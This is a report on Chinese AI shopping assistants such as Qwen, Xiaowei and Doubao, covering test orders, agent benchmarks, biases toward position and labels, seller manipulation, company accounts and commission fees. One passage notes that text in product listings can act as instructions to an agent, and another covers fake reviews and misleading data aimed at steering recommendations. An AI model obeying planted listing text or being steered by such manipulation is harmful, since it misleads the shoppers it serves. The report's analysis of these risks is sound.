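How well an order goes depends a lot on how much the customer specifies. The Yicai reporter whose milk tea Zheng described had specified everything from the shop to the sugar, so Xiaowei only had to find the matching options. The Economist's correspondent, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, asked only for a "special coffee". The rose-petal vinegar is hard to call an error because it fit that request, but a human barista would probably have asked what he meant.

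Qwen made a clearer mistake on 15 January, the day Alibaba announced its ordering functions, when a columnist asked for a strawberry cake for four people with plenty of fruit. 經濟通's *實測阿里千問AI訂外賣，做Agent未夠醒目！* (2026) reports that Qwen prepared an order for four eight-inch cakes, and the columnist had to correct the size, filling and quantity by hand.

A second tester, who had no particular shop in mind, had to scroll through Qwen's suggestions dish by dish and could not see the shops' ratings or reviews. Paying through Alipay was easy, but tracking the delivery or changing the address meant switching to Taobao. The missing ratings were the most serious problem, because shoppers need something like them to check whether the AI has picked a decent restaurant. Alibaba may have fixed these first-day problems since.

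Xiaowei handled an awkward request better in June. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *实测微信AI“小微”* (2026), a reporter asked for a coconut latte from the nearest Luckin, without ice or added sugar. Xiaowei replied that the shop offered the drink only "iced" or "hot", and suggested choosing one of those or trying another shop. After the reporter chose and confirmed, Meituan's mini-program opened with the drink already selected, and the reporter only had to complete the address and payment.

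The reporter then asked Xiaowei in one request to order a latte, call a taxi to the newspaper's office and message a friend. Several places matched the office's name, so Xiaowei asked which one to use. It also found the friend, although the reporter had not used the exact name saved in WeChat. The reporter had to confirm each of the three actions.

The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 set Xiaowei harder tasks in early July, which *实测微信小微* (2026) describes:

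| Request | How far Xiaowei got |
|---|---|
| A coconut latte from Luckin | Right drink, ready for payment, but the user had to step in at least once |
| A taxi to Beijing South railway station | Right destination, ready to confirm |
| A five-star hotel near Hangzhou's West Lake for under 500 yuan | Right city and date, but it set the price filter to "above 400 yuan" |
| A window seat on a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai | Listed the trains, then left the seat and passenger details to the user |
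| A latte, a nearby hotpot restaurant and a message, in one request | Right latte, no restaurant, wrong message |

Xiaowei noticed its mistake with the hotel filter and cleared it, but then failed to set the filter correctly and asked the user to do it. According to 钛媒体, such failures happen because Xiaowei can use only the controls that mini-program developers have opened to it. Developers more often open simple fields, such as a date or a destination, than filters, seat maps and passenger forms.

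When given the combined request, Xiaowei searched for hotpot but found only coffee mini-programs, apparently because it was still influenced by the latte. It was also supposed to draft a message politely saying that the user didn't want to work overtime, but it wrote "ready to set off", which was left over from an earlier test. It had handled the same restaurant search and a similar message well when the tester asked for each separately.

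钛媒体 also compared the coffee order with Qwen's, which went more smoothly thanks to Qwen's direct connections to Alibaba's own services.

None of these trials gives a success rate. 钛媒体 ordered coffee several times but published no count, and the two requests with three parts had opposite results. Leikeji reported that some Xiaowei testers also complained that it confused today with tomorrow, which could ruin a hotel booking.

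### How small errors add up

The pattern in 钛媒体's tests is what one would expect if small errors add up over a long task, as they do for screen-operating agents. An order with ten steps, each 98% reliable, does better than one with 20 but still fails fairly often:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 orders in 100 go wrong.

Retries help a great deal if the assistant notices its mistakes. If it spots 80% of them and tries each failed step once more, with the same 98% chance, the reliability of each step becomes:

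0.98 + (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.996

Ten such steps all succeed about 96% of the time, assuming the assistant can undo a mistake. It can clear a filter and try again, but it may not be able to take back a message or cancel a meal that the kitchen has started.

Confirmation lets the user catch wrong orders but does not make the assistant more accurate. Suppose the assistant makes no retries and the user notices nine out of ten wrong orders on the confirmation screen. Of the 18 wrong orders in 100, she catches about 16 and has to correct them or start again, while the other two are delivered.

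At an error rate of two in 100, someone who ordered twice a week would get the wrong thing about twice a year. Huxiu cites an American survey by the lender Synchrony and Oxford Economics, in which 74% of consumers said they would stop or pause using an AI that bought the wrong item. People often forgive more than they say they will in surveys, especially when the mistake costs 20 yuan. Still, an assistant probably needs to be more reliable than this for people to use it every day without checking.

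Confirmation also catches only mistakes that appear on the screen. A user can easily spot an order for four cakes instead of one, but not a cheaper coupon that the assistant overlooked or a better restaurant that it never suggested.

### Benchmarks for meals, coupons and travel

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so they can provide the success rates that reporters' trials lack. Most of the relevant benchmarks test an AI model in a simulated shop, which means they measure the model behind an assistant more than the finished app.

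*VitaBench* (2025), from Meituan's LongCat team, was one of the first benchmarks to resemble everyday errands. Its 400 tasks and 66 tools simulate food delivery, visits to restaurants and shops, and travel booking. Another AI plays the customer and gradually reveals the customer's requirements. The agent must usually search 5 to 20 businesses, sometimes with more than 100 products, and most of the options fail at least one requirement. The agent gets no credit for a task unless it meets every requirement.

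The best model completed 48.3% of tasks within a single area, such as delivery, and 30.0% of tasks that combined several. Reasoning errors made up 61.8% of failures and tool-use errors 21.1%. The scores come from older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

#### Remembering what a customer likes

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up test from Meituan and several universities, examines whether an agent can learn a customer's tastes. It uses 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The agent has to work these out from past conversations, orders and searches, many of them irrelevant, and some preferences change over time.

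Chen and colleagues ran every task four times. These are the scores of four models that could reason before answering and could see the user's whole history:

| Model | Average success | Succeeded at least once in four runs | Succeeded all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 66.4% | 33.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 47.4% | 68.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 64.9% | 29.5% |
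| Qwen3-Max | 28.4% | 49.9% | 10.5% |

The last two columns provide a check on the calculation about retries. If Claude had an independent 50.3% chance on every run of every task, it would succeed at least once on 94% of tasks and all four times on only 6%. It actually succeeded at least once on 66% and all four times on 34%. Claude therefore got roughly a third of the tasks right on every run and another third wrong on every run, while its results on the remaining third varied between runs.

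Trying again therefore helps less than the calculation implies, because an assistant that misunderstands what a customer likes will probably misunderstand it again. The same figures are more encouraging for someone who repeats a few simple errands, since an assistant that got yesterday's order right is more likely than average to get today's right.

Agents did particularly badly when they needed to notice that information was missing. Claude models averaged 46.0% on ordinary personalised tasks but 27.4% on tasks where they first had to ask the user or look something up. DeepSeek's models fell from 44.1% to 27.8%. The special coffee is a mild example. Xiaowei's question about the newspaper's address shows that an assistant can ask, at least when a search returns several obvious matches.

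Telling the models the user's preferences outright raised DeepSeek's score only to 52.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying them. The models also did worse when they had to rely on stored memory. Doubao's average fell from 47.4% to 42.8% with one kind of memory and to 33.9% with another. A commercial assistant can't reread years of chats and orders for every request, so the lower figures may be closer to ordinary use.

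#### Combining products and coupons

China Youth Daily's respondents most liked to have AI compare prices and combine coupons, and JD.com's researchers have tested agents on a very similar task. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 291 shopping tasks, such as buying the parts for a computer or ordering a meal for a group. Each task came with a budget and five or six coupons, some of which could not be combined.

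The earlier *ShoppingBench* (2025) had 3,310 requests and more than 2.5 million products, but Li and colleagues think it only partly covers budgets and coupons. In their own test, software recalculates the bill for each basket an agent proposes, so any basket that meets the request counts as a success.

To pass, the agent must choose suitable products, use the best legal combination of coupons and stay within the budget. It must also explain the basket clearly and report the prices correctly. These are the pass rates for some of the models when they reasoned before answering:

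| Model | Suitable products | Coupons and budget | Clear explanation | Correct prices | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 90.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.1% | 63.6% | 89.3% | 80.1% | 34.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 56.7% | 46.4% | 81.8% | 69.4% | 17.5% |

Multiplying GPT-5.5's scores on the four parts of the task predicts a success rate of 58.7%, close to the 61.2% it achieved. The model did well on each part, but its errors added up, and it failed the full task almost 40% of the time.

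Doubao's model found the best permitted combination of coupons on 56.0% of tasks when it reasoned first and on 15.5% when it answered directly. Shoppers who ask an assistant to combine their coupons should probably check the result before they pay, as Chen Liying does.

The overall scores somewhat understate how useful the agents would be to a shopper, because a basket with the right products but a poor explanation counts as a failure, even though the customer might be happy with it. Li and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to build the tasks, which may have given that model an advantage.

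A finished app can avoid some of these errors by leaving less to the model. Luckin's system, for example, calculates the discount and returns the coupon codes, so the assistant doesn't have to work out which coupons to apply. An app connected to Taobao could do the same for a single order. This would be harder for a basket from several shops, and harder still if the coupons came from rival platforms.

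Doubao's model ranked near the top in Chen and colleagues' test and near the bottom in this one. Neither result is a good basis for ranking the apps.

### Phone agents in Chinese apps

Agents that work through the screen face the same problems and also have to find the right button. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built imitations of 17 popular apps. Nine are Chinese, including WeChat, JD.com, the travel app Ctrip and the delivery app Ele.me, which Alibaba has renamed Taobao Instant Commerce. They reset each app before every task, so all 19 agents started from the same screen. An agent passed if it reached the right result by any route within 50 steps.

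Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 50% of all tasks and 60% of those in Chinese apps. Doubao-Seed-1.6 completed 51% of the tasks in Chinese apps, but the newer Doubao-Seed-2.0 completed only 36%. Qwen-3.6-Plus completed 40%. On 29% of the tasks, every agent failed.

Longer tasks were harder, though the decline was uneven. Feng and colleagues measured length by the number of steps a person needed:

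| Steps a person needed | Claude Opus 4.7's success | Expected if each step had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 59% | 59% for 5 steps |
| 6 to 10 | 54% | 43% for 8 steps |
| 11 or more | 28% | 31% for 11 steps |

The calculation is fairly accurate for the short and long tasks but predicts too little success on the medium-length ones. Some of the difference must come from what the steps involve, since tapping "next" five times is easier than reading one crowded page correctly.

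Tasks that required applying a numerical limit were especially difficult. Claude got 43% of them right, Gemini 3 Pro 24% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 about 10%. Judging by the scores, there were probably only around 21 such tasks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the tasks involved the same sort of condition that Xiaowei got backwards when it looked for a hotel under 500 yuan.

Real apps may be harder than Feng and colleagues' imitations, which leave out changing advertisements and recommendations. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) warns that high benchmark scores do not reliably predict an agent's performance on a real phone. It introduces a test based on real users' requests, in which most tasks involve several apps. Agents get partial credit for completing some sub-goals, so their scores are higher than they would be under all-or-nothing scoring. For example, an agent could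 get credit for selecting a latte even if it can't reach the payment page to complete the order.

Other Chinese researchers have tested agents on real phones. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) uses three phones with 80 apps and real, verified accounts, because many commercial apps crash or refuse logins on simulated phones. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) covers 104 apps with 409 everyday tasks. Outsiders normally can't check a real app's records to see whether an order exists, so that test relies on an AI judge to review what the agent did. A drawback of using real apps is that two agents may see different prices or pop-ups on the same task.

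Newer models would probably beat most of these benchmark scores. But in 2026 good models still failed at errands that people find trivial, so it seems sensible that the assistants stop before payment.

### What agents choose when several products would do

An AI agent can follow every instruction and still favour some products for poor reasons. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tests this by randomly varying the position, price and labels of products on a shopping page, then recording which one the agent buys.

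The multipliers below show how much each change affects the odds of a purchase. They come from the paper's estimates, read in the usual way as effects on the logarithm of the odds. A multiplier of 2 means the change doubles the odds.

| Change to the product | August 2025 | September 2025 | September, told to ignore position | September, told to ignore position and put price first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
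| Moved to the top row | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Given an "overall pick" label | 6.7 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Given a "sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Made 10% more expensive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The "overall pick" label had by far the largest effect of the four. If the AI would otherwise have chosen a product one time in five, the August multiplier would raise that to more than three times in five. The label may normally reflect good sales and few returns, but the experiment assigned it at random, so the AI's preference for labeled products had no basis in the products themselves.

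Agents were slightly less likely to buy a product marked as sponsored, so a platform that wanted to steer them would do better to move the product up the page or give it a badge. China's tech companies say in private that they are keeping advertising money out of recommendations, but shoppers can't check this from the conversation because the platform may have ranked the products before the model received them.

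Telling the AI to ignore position weakened the effect of the top row but did not remove it. Adding an instruction to put price first made it much more sensitive to price and much less influenced by the label. Shoppers can therefore reduce some of the bias by saying what matters to them, although the AI may then give too little weight to quality.

The effect of the top row also grew considerably between August and September 2025, although the default instructions stayed the same. A seller who changed nothing could gain or lose customers because of such a shift, and shoppers would have no reason to notice.

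These numbers should not be applied directly to Qwen or Doubao, because the experiment used a page with rows and columns, whereas Qwen can query Taobao's database and show a few results in a conversation. The general problem probably applies to them too, since a database also returns results in some order and with some labels. Position could have an even stronger effect on a phone if the shopper sees only three products.

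Chen and colleagues examined the failures of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that the agents often picked highly rated or popular items over ones that suited the user. That is reasonable when an assistant knows nothing about the user's tastes, but not when her order history shows that she dislikes spicy food. If assistants do the same in real apps, they will send more business to shops that are already popular, and new restaurants will find it harder to get their first customers.

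Sellers may also have agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, lets AI buyers search for businesses, question their AI representatives, negotiate and pay. Microsoft designed it to measure how much customers gain from such a market and how vulnerable the agents are to bias and manipulation. Such experiments will become more relevant to China if Alibaba's opening of Qwen to other companies' agents leads to real bargaining between agents.

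### How sellers try to influence the answer

Sellers have long tried to appear near the top of search results. With AI shopping, they also try to get the assistant to mention their products, which the industry calls generative engine optimisation (GEO). Huxiu describes GEO as partly useful and partly open to abuse.

Accurate product descriptions help both sellers and customers. Suppose a customer wants a washing machine that costs less than 3,000 yuan, is no more than 60 centimetres wide and comes with installation. A seller who gives the width only in a photograph may lose the sale because the AI assistant can't read it. Listing the width, price and installation terms as text lets the assistant check all three requirements.

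GEO becomes manipulation when it leads the AI to recommend a product that does not meet the user's needs. Huxiu's examples include fake reviews, large amounts of promotional content and misleading product data. If a seller lists a 65-centimetre machine as 60 centimetres, the AI may rank it first, and the customer may discover the error only when the machine doesn't fit in her kitchen.

The boundary is less clear when every statement is true. A company could publish a hundred articles that praise its washing machine's quiet motor and never mention its poor repair record. A person might recognise the hundredth article as advertising, but an AI could take the repetition as evidence that many people agree. A useful test is whether the material would help a customer who read all of it and knew who had paid for it.

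An assistant's exposure to misleading content depends on where it gets its information. One that relies on the open web can pick up promotional articles from anywhere. One that searches a shop's catalogue avoids many of these, but it still depends on sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews. The platform has more power to remove false descriptions and reviews, but it also earns money from the sellers.

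Shoppers' impressions, such as those the Shanghai consumer council collected, can't show whether a recommendation was manipulated. A tester could find out by sending the same request many times, changing one thing about a product, such as its reviews or its seller's advertising budget, and checking whether the recommendation changes. Platforms could run this test easily, but outsiders can't normally see or control what a seller spends.

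OpenAI bars advertisements from influencing ChatGPT's answers and requires them to be labeled and shown separately, according to Huxiu. A similar rule in China would deal with paid placement but not fake reviews, because the platform may not know that they are fake.

An agent may treat words in a listing or message as instructions, so text from outsiders is a security risk as well as a commercial one. Southern Metropolis Daily reports that Xiaowei does not read the screen or imitate taps, and that its access to services requires two authorisations. This limits what a misleading page could make it do. But Xiaowei must still read product names and descriptions to place an order, so a dishonest seller could influence what it asks the user to confirm.

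## What fees, subsidies and accounts show about who pays

Most features of Qwen, Doubao and Xiaowei are free to users in China, although the company behind each assistant pays for the computing that every request uses. For now, the companies cover that cost mainly with money from older businesses, such as the fees sellers pay to reach shoppers on Taobao. ByteDance has also begun charging hotels and other local businesses a separate commission on orders that come through Doubao.

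### Why users don't pay

Subscriptions are hard to sell in China. Oman Observer's *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), a Reuters commentary, quotes a Tencent executive who said in 2025 that it was "actually very hard to use the user-paid model" there. ByteDance has a paid tier for some of Doubao's features, but The Economist, in an article in Hindustan Times, expected competition to keep most services free. Charging for lunch orders is especially hard because users who dislike the fee can go back to the delivery app.

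The Reuters commentary also expressed doubt that free tea would win much loyalty. It compared the Lunar New Year giveaways with the previous year's price war in food delivery, and noted that companies had not yet found a way to earn money from AI apps once the promotions ended.

### The price war and the 40% fall in profit

Alibaba has been paying for AI and a subsidy war with Meituan at the same time, which makes its accounts easy to misread. According to Inside Retail, it joined JD.com in that war by launching Taobao Instant Commerce in April 2025, and later committed 50 billion yuan to the service.

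The Economist's 40% figure comes from the first quarter of 2026, when adjusted operating profit at Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce division fell to 24.0 billion yuan, from 39.7 billion a year earlier. Alibaba (2026) attributed the fall to spending on instant delivery, "user experiences" and technology, in that order. It did not say how much it spent on each, and the technology spending may include AI features for Taobao.

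Alibaba counted the Qwen app under "all others", a mixed group that also included Amap and Hema, rather than in that division. The group's loss grew from 3.4 billion yuan to 21.2 billion. Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to its technology businesses, including the cost of attracting users to Qwen. The Lunar New Year budget could explain at most about a sixth of the increase.

E-commerce profit fell by 15.7 billion yuan, while the loss in the group containing Qwen grew by 17.7 billion. AI may have cost Alibaba about as much as the price war that quarter, but the 40% figure excludes most of the AI cost.

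Alibaba reorganised its divisions in the following quarter. Its e-commerce figures now include international sales and Hema, and Qwen is grouped with the company's AI laboratories and its office agent. The first row of this table therefore can't be compared with the others.

| Quarter of 2026 | E-commerce profit (a year earlier) | Loss in the division with Qwen (a year earlier) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 24.0 billion yuan (39.7) | 21.2 billion yuan (3.4) |
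| April to June | 39.7 billion (40.0) | 13.9 billion (3.2) |
| July to September | 38.9 billion (11.3) | 10.5 billion (3.4) |

Alibaba's profits fell before it relaunched the Qwen app, so the new assistant can't have caused the fall. E-commerce profit dropped from 40.0 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 to 11.3 billion in the third. Alibaba (2025) reported that adjusted operating profit for the whole group was down 78% in that third quarter, and again named instant delivery first among the causes. The relaunch came in November, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit* (2025).

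E-commerce profit rose 243% in the third quarter of 2026, which Alibaba (2026) attributed mainly to smaller losses on instant delivery. Qwen had little to do with this recovery either. Instant delivery still loses money, but Jiang Fan, who runs Alibaba's e-commerce, expects it to become profitable overall in the financial year ending March 2029.

Meituan is a useful comparison because it fought the same price war while spending less on AI. Its core local business, which includes food delivery, went from a profit of 14.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024 to a loss of 14.1 billion yuan a year later. Marketing costs rose 91% to 34.3 billion yuan over the same period, according to 星島頭條's *美團上季經調整轉蝕160億符預期 料第四季延續虧損趨勢* (2025).

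By the third quarter of 2026, Meituan's core business was profitable again, making 5.7 billion yuan. 聯合新聞網's *外賣大戰降溫 美團Q3轉虧為盈* (2026) reports that the company credited calmer competition, larger orders and tighter marketing budgets. Chinese officials had repeatedly urged the platforms to compete more rationally. Research and development spending rose 11.3%, or about 0.8 billion yuan, to 7.7 billion, and Meituan attributed the increase to AI, including its consumer assistant. The core business's result improved by 19.8 billion yuan. Research spending leaves out some AI costs, such as buying chips, but the price war clearly affected Meituan's profits far more than AI did.

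AI spending and subsidies may now be competing for the same money. 經濟通 reports that UBS analysts think Alibaba and ByteDance are putting more into AI and becoming more disciplined about subsidies for delivery and local services. Meituan benefits from this, and it expects to spend less on AI equipment in 2027 because it has already ordered much of the computing it needs.

### What a free assistant costs

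Alibaba does not publish a separate result for the Qwen app, as Exame points out. A rough ceiling comes from assuming that Qwen caused the whole 10.5-billion-yuan loss in its division and dividing this by QuestMobile's estimate of 158 million monthly users:

10,500,000,000 yuan ÷ 3 months ÷ 158,000,000 users ≈ 22 yuan per user per month

Twenty-two yuan is slightly less than the value of one of February's tea coupons. The true figure is probably well below that, because the division also pays to develop AI models that Alibaba sells to businesses. But Alibaba Group had already named the cost of running Qwen as a reason for the division's larger loss in the second quarter, so serving users is not a trivial expense.

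Alibaba can afford the loss in Qwen's division. Sellers on Taobao and Tmall paid it 75.0 billion yuan in advertising and other fees in the third quarter, about seven times that loss. Its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, also made 8.8 billion yuan in adjusted profit.

Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, or 83.3 billion without its new AI products, according to IT之家. These products reduced profit by about 15.2 billion yuan, or 18%. Profit fell 6%, but would have grown 8% without them. The 15.2 billion presumably includes the office agent WorkBuddy as well as Xiaowei and Yuanbao, so it can't be treated as the cost of everyday tasks alone.

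Tencent expects Xiaowei to cost less per quarter after a full launch than Yuanbao did earlier in 2026. Tencent had to promote Yuanbao with cash gifts, but it can put Xiaowei in front of WeChat's users without paying for downloads.

Spending on data centres and other equipment is much larger. Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. The Standard reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing.

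The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. In August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing and data centres. Existing shareholders thus bear part of the cost, and by November 2026 Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40% for the year. Most of this equipment is not for shopping assistants. Both companies also sell computing to businesses, and the same server may both answer shoppers' questions and write software for a business customer.

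### How ByteDance has begun to charge for Doubao

ByteDance is private and does not publish comparable quarterly accounts, but its changes to Doubao show how it hopes to make money. It added Douyin livestreams to the assistant in October, and by late November it was sending users unsolicited shopping coupons.

ByteDance is also subsidizing users who try Doubao's shopping functions. For Singles' Day, they could unlock coupons by using functions such as price comparison and order tracking, according to 紫牛新闻's *豆包参与电商双11上线新功能，打通用户购物与商家经营链路* (2026). The promotion advertised subsidies of up to 1,000 yuan, and ByteDance added vouchers for return postage. Merchants could join a scheme to offer discounts exclusive to Doubao, sharing the cost with the platform.

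Sellers of goods do not have to pay or register separately to appear in Doubao, because ByteDance copies their Douyin listings automatically. A new panel shows them how often Doubao displayed their products, how many people clicked, how much they bought and how much money was refunded. Because these results are specific to Doubao, they help a seller decide whether to pay for a discount there, and would be just as useful for deciding whether to buy advertising.

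#### Twelve percent on a hotel room

Local services already cost extra. Since August 2026, ByteDance has charged a separate commission when a customer goes from Doubao to Douyin's local-services business and buys something. These are the rates that Huxiu gives:

| Type of business | Service fee | Total with a 0.6% payment fee |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity care | 17.4% | 18% |
| Education and training | 13.4% | 14% |
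| Hotels | 11.4% | 12% |
| Home furnishing and decoration | 11.4% | 12% |
| Leisure and entertainment | 9.4% | 10% |
| Sport and fitness | 8.4% | 9% |

Huxiu adds the payment fee only for hotels. The other totals here also include it, on the assumption that it applies to them too. This seems likely because adding the fee makes every rate a round number.

A hotel pays about 8% on an ordinary Douyin booking. For a room that costs 1,000 yuan, the difference is:

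Through Doubao: 1,000 × 12% = 120 yuan

Through Douyin: 1,000 × 8% = 80 yuan

The hotel keeps 880 yuan from a Doubao booking instead of 920. To keep 920, it would have to raise the price to about 1,045 yuan, and the guest would then be paying for an assistant that is nominally free.

The extra commission can still be worth paying. Suppose cleaning and breakfast cost the hotel 200 yuan and the room would otherwise be empty. A guest who would not have come without Doubao brings in 680 yuan after costs and commission. A guest who would have booked through Douyin anyway costs the hotel an extra 40 yuan. The hotel comes out ahead if more than about one in 18 Doubao guests is new. It does worse if its rooms would have filled anyway, or if Doubao mostly attracts people who used to book directly.

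### Will recommendations follow advertising?

China's tech giants have privately assured The Economist that advertising money does not influence their assistants' recommendations, though the magazine thought this might have to change. The assurances count as some evidence, but they are anonymous, and a company can drop a private promise without telling anyone. They also cover only advertising, so other payments could still influence recommendations.

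Baidu is the discouraging precedent, because it put more advertising in its search results once Google's departure left it with little competition. Qwen and Doubao don't have that kind of monopoly, so Baidu's history is a better guide to what the eventual winner might do than to how the companies will behave while they are still competing.

Seller fees, including advertising, brought in more than a quarter of Alibaba's revenue in the third quarter, and Tencent's advertising revenue grew 19% to 43 billion yuan. If shoppers ask Qwen instead of browsing Taobao's search results, they will see fewer of the advertisements that sellers now buy. Alibaba would then lose some of that income unless it could earn it through Qwen.

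Shoppers who arrive from an AI may also be unusually valuable to advertisers. Huxiu cites an Adobe analysis of American retail sites, which found that revenue per visit in July 2026 was 53% higher for visits from AI than for other visits. A shop that would pay 1 yuan for an ordinary visit could therefore pay 1.53 yuan for one from an AI and spend the same share of its revenue on advertising. Part of the difference must be because people who click through from a chatbot have often nearly decided to buy, but that may not matter to a shop deciding what to bid.

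Commissions alone might not capture enough of this value. Huxiu forecasts that by 2030 AI will influence 28% of China's online sales of physical goods, but that people will complete only 8% inside an assistant. A company that charged only for orders completed in its assistant would earn nothing on the other 20%, though advertising could reach those shoppers. The forecast is speculative, but more people already ask an AI about products than buy through one.

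Even without advertising, commissions give a platform reasons to favour some products. At a 12% commission, ByteDance earns 120 yuan from a 1,000-yuan hotel room and 72 yuan from a 600-yuan one. Its commission rate for maternity care is also twice its rate for gym memberships. It is unknown whether these incentives affect Doubao's recommendations, but ByteDance could steer people towards expensive rooms without breaking its promise about advertising.

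Advertising money can also influence an assistant's choices indirectly. Since early 2026, Alibaba has tied the subsidies it gives some merchants to how much they spend on marketing with it. If a merchant uses the subsidy to cut its prices, even an unbiased assistant looking for the cheapest kettle will be more likely to choose that merchant's. This influence is fairly benign because the shopper gets a cheaper kettle, but a rival with no marketing budget can lose the sale.

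The usual reply is that a company would be foolish to do any of this because people would stop trusting its assistant. The American survey by Synchrony that Huxiu cites gives that view some support. In it, 60% of consumers said they would stop or pause using an AI that recommended a poor product, and more cared about transparency (77%) than about saving time (58%).

But users can punish only what they notice. Guests can tell on arrival that a hotel is bad, but they may not notice that a decent one cost 100 yuan more than an equally good one nearby. Experiments have found that agents favour products for their position or labels, and a shopper shown three sensible suggestions would have no way to tell that this had happened. Switching is easy because many people already use more than one assistant, but it would not help much if all the assistants took money from sellers. Shoppers who gave up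 on AI would mostly return to Taobao and Douyin, which already carry advertising.

Huxiu argues that an assistant that only recommends can be funded by advertising and commissions, but one that buys things for people has to take responsibility for mistakes and refunds, or people won't let it buy. That favours charging for completed purchases or services over charging for advertising. For example, a platform that loses its commission when a customer returns a pair of shoes has some reason to find shoes that fit.

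The companies therefore seem more likely to show clearly labelled advertisements beside the answers than to secretly sell the top recommendation, at least while they are competing for users. The risk of paid recommendations will probably grow if one assistant wins or if investors lose patience with the losses.

### Brands, small shops and livestream sellers

Free listing in Doubao spares small merchants the cost of joining another platform. The new panel also shows sellers what people often ask for but few shops supply, and one click starts a listing with the category and keywords filled in. A small shop that makes waterproof coats for dogs could discover demand that it could not afford to research. But other sellers can see the same suggestion, and a large factory may be able to respond faster and more cheaply.

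Large brands have other advantages, since they can afford the discounts that Doubao asks merchants to help fund and the staff to keep product data accurate. More than a million brands took part in Tmall's 2026 Singles' Day sale, far more than any assistant can mention. A place among the three it shows may be worth much more than fourth place.

Brands can also lose sales over mistakes they didn't make. About three-quarters of respondents to the Synchrony survey said they would buy less from a brand, or stop buying from it, after an AI shopping error. Presumably some would do so even when the assistant was at fault, for example because it ordered a jacket in the wrong size.

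Doubao gives livestream sellers a new source of viewers by carrying their broadcasts, but it also threatens their sales by letting shoppers upload a screenshot of a product and compare prices on other platforms. Hosts rely on people buying quickly, before the offer ends, and a viewer who stops to check whether the same face cream is cheaper elsewhere may not come back. Comparing individual hosts' sales before and after October would show which effect is larger.

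### Shop staff and couriers

Huxiu expects AI to shift money towards whoever controls the customer's request and whoever delivers and services the product. The work in between, such as writing listings, buying advertisements and improving shop pages, would lose value. People now do much of this work, and the platforms are selling software to take it over. In October, Alibaba launched an agent for merchants that handles store operations, sales analysis, advertising and customer service. Meituan has a similar agent for restaurants that analyses their business and manages their reviews.

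A couple who run a small shop might be glad to stop answering questions about sizes at midnight, while a seller with 50 customer-service staff might decide it needs only 20. The product descriptions show which tasks are exposed to automation, but not how many people have lost or gained work. Alibaba's headcount barely changed between March and June 2026, at about 132,000, but that figure does not include people who work for the shops on its platforms.

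A courier has to deliver the coffee however the customer orders it, so an assistant affects couriers mainly if it changes how many orders people place, or which kind.

The price war has probably mattered more to riders' income so far. Meituan raised its subsidies to riders in the third quarter of 2025 to keep deliveries reliable during the price war. A year later, subsidies across the industry had eased, and cheap orders made up a shrinking share of Meituan's business. Fewer cheap orders could mean fewer trips, although riders' pay also depends on how much Meituan pays per trip. JPMorgan expects social insurance for riders to become a significant new cost for Meituan in 2027, alongside higher spending on AI.

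## What the disputes over access between companies show

China's tech companies compete to be where users start everyday tasks, partly by controlling access to their apps. The most revealing dispute is over a phone that ByteDance and ZTE launched in December 2025. Its assistant could shop on Taobao without Alibaba's help, and within a week several of China's biggest apps had stopped working normally on the phone.

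### A phone that could use everyone's apps

The phone, the Nubia M153, went on sale on 1 December for 3,499 yuan (about $495) as a prototype for developers and people in the industry. It sold out immediately, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). The Economist reported, in the article that Hindustan Times reprinted, that the two companies made only about 30,000 phones.

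The phone's Doubao assistant could use apps including Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and the travel site Trip.com by controlling the screen. 快科技 describes users asking it for the best price on any platform. The assistant then looked for the same product in several shops, collected the coupons and ordered from the cheapest, leaving the user to pay. This is only about level 3 on the five-level scale, but the assistant did it across rival companies' shops, whereas Qwen mostly uses Alibaba's.

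ZTE gave ByteDance's assistant a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which let it tap and type in other companies' apps. Phone makers usually reserve this permission for their own system software, as Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) explain in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*.

Problems began within two days. When the assistant tried to run WeChat, the app displayed an error message about an "abnormality in the login environment" and logged the user out. The apps of two state banks told users to switch off the assistant before continuing. By 6 December, Taobao, its instant-delivery service, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the ticket seller Damai were reportedly blocking logins too, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). Caixin reports that Alipay also restricted the phone.

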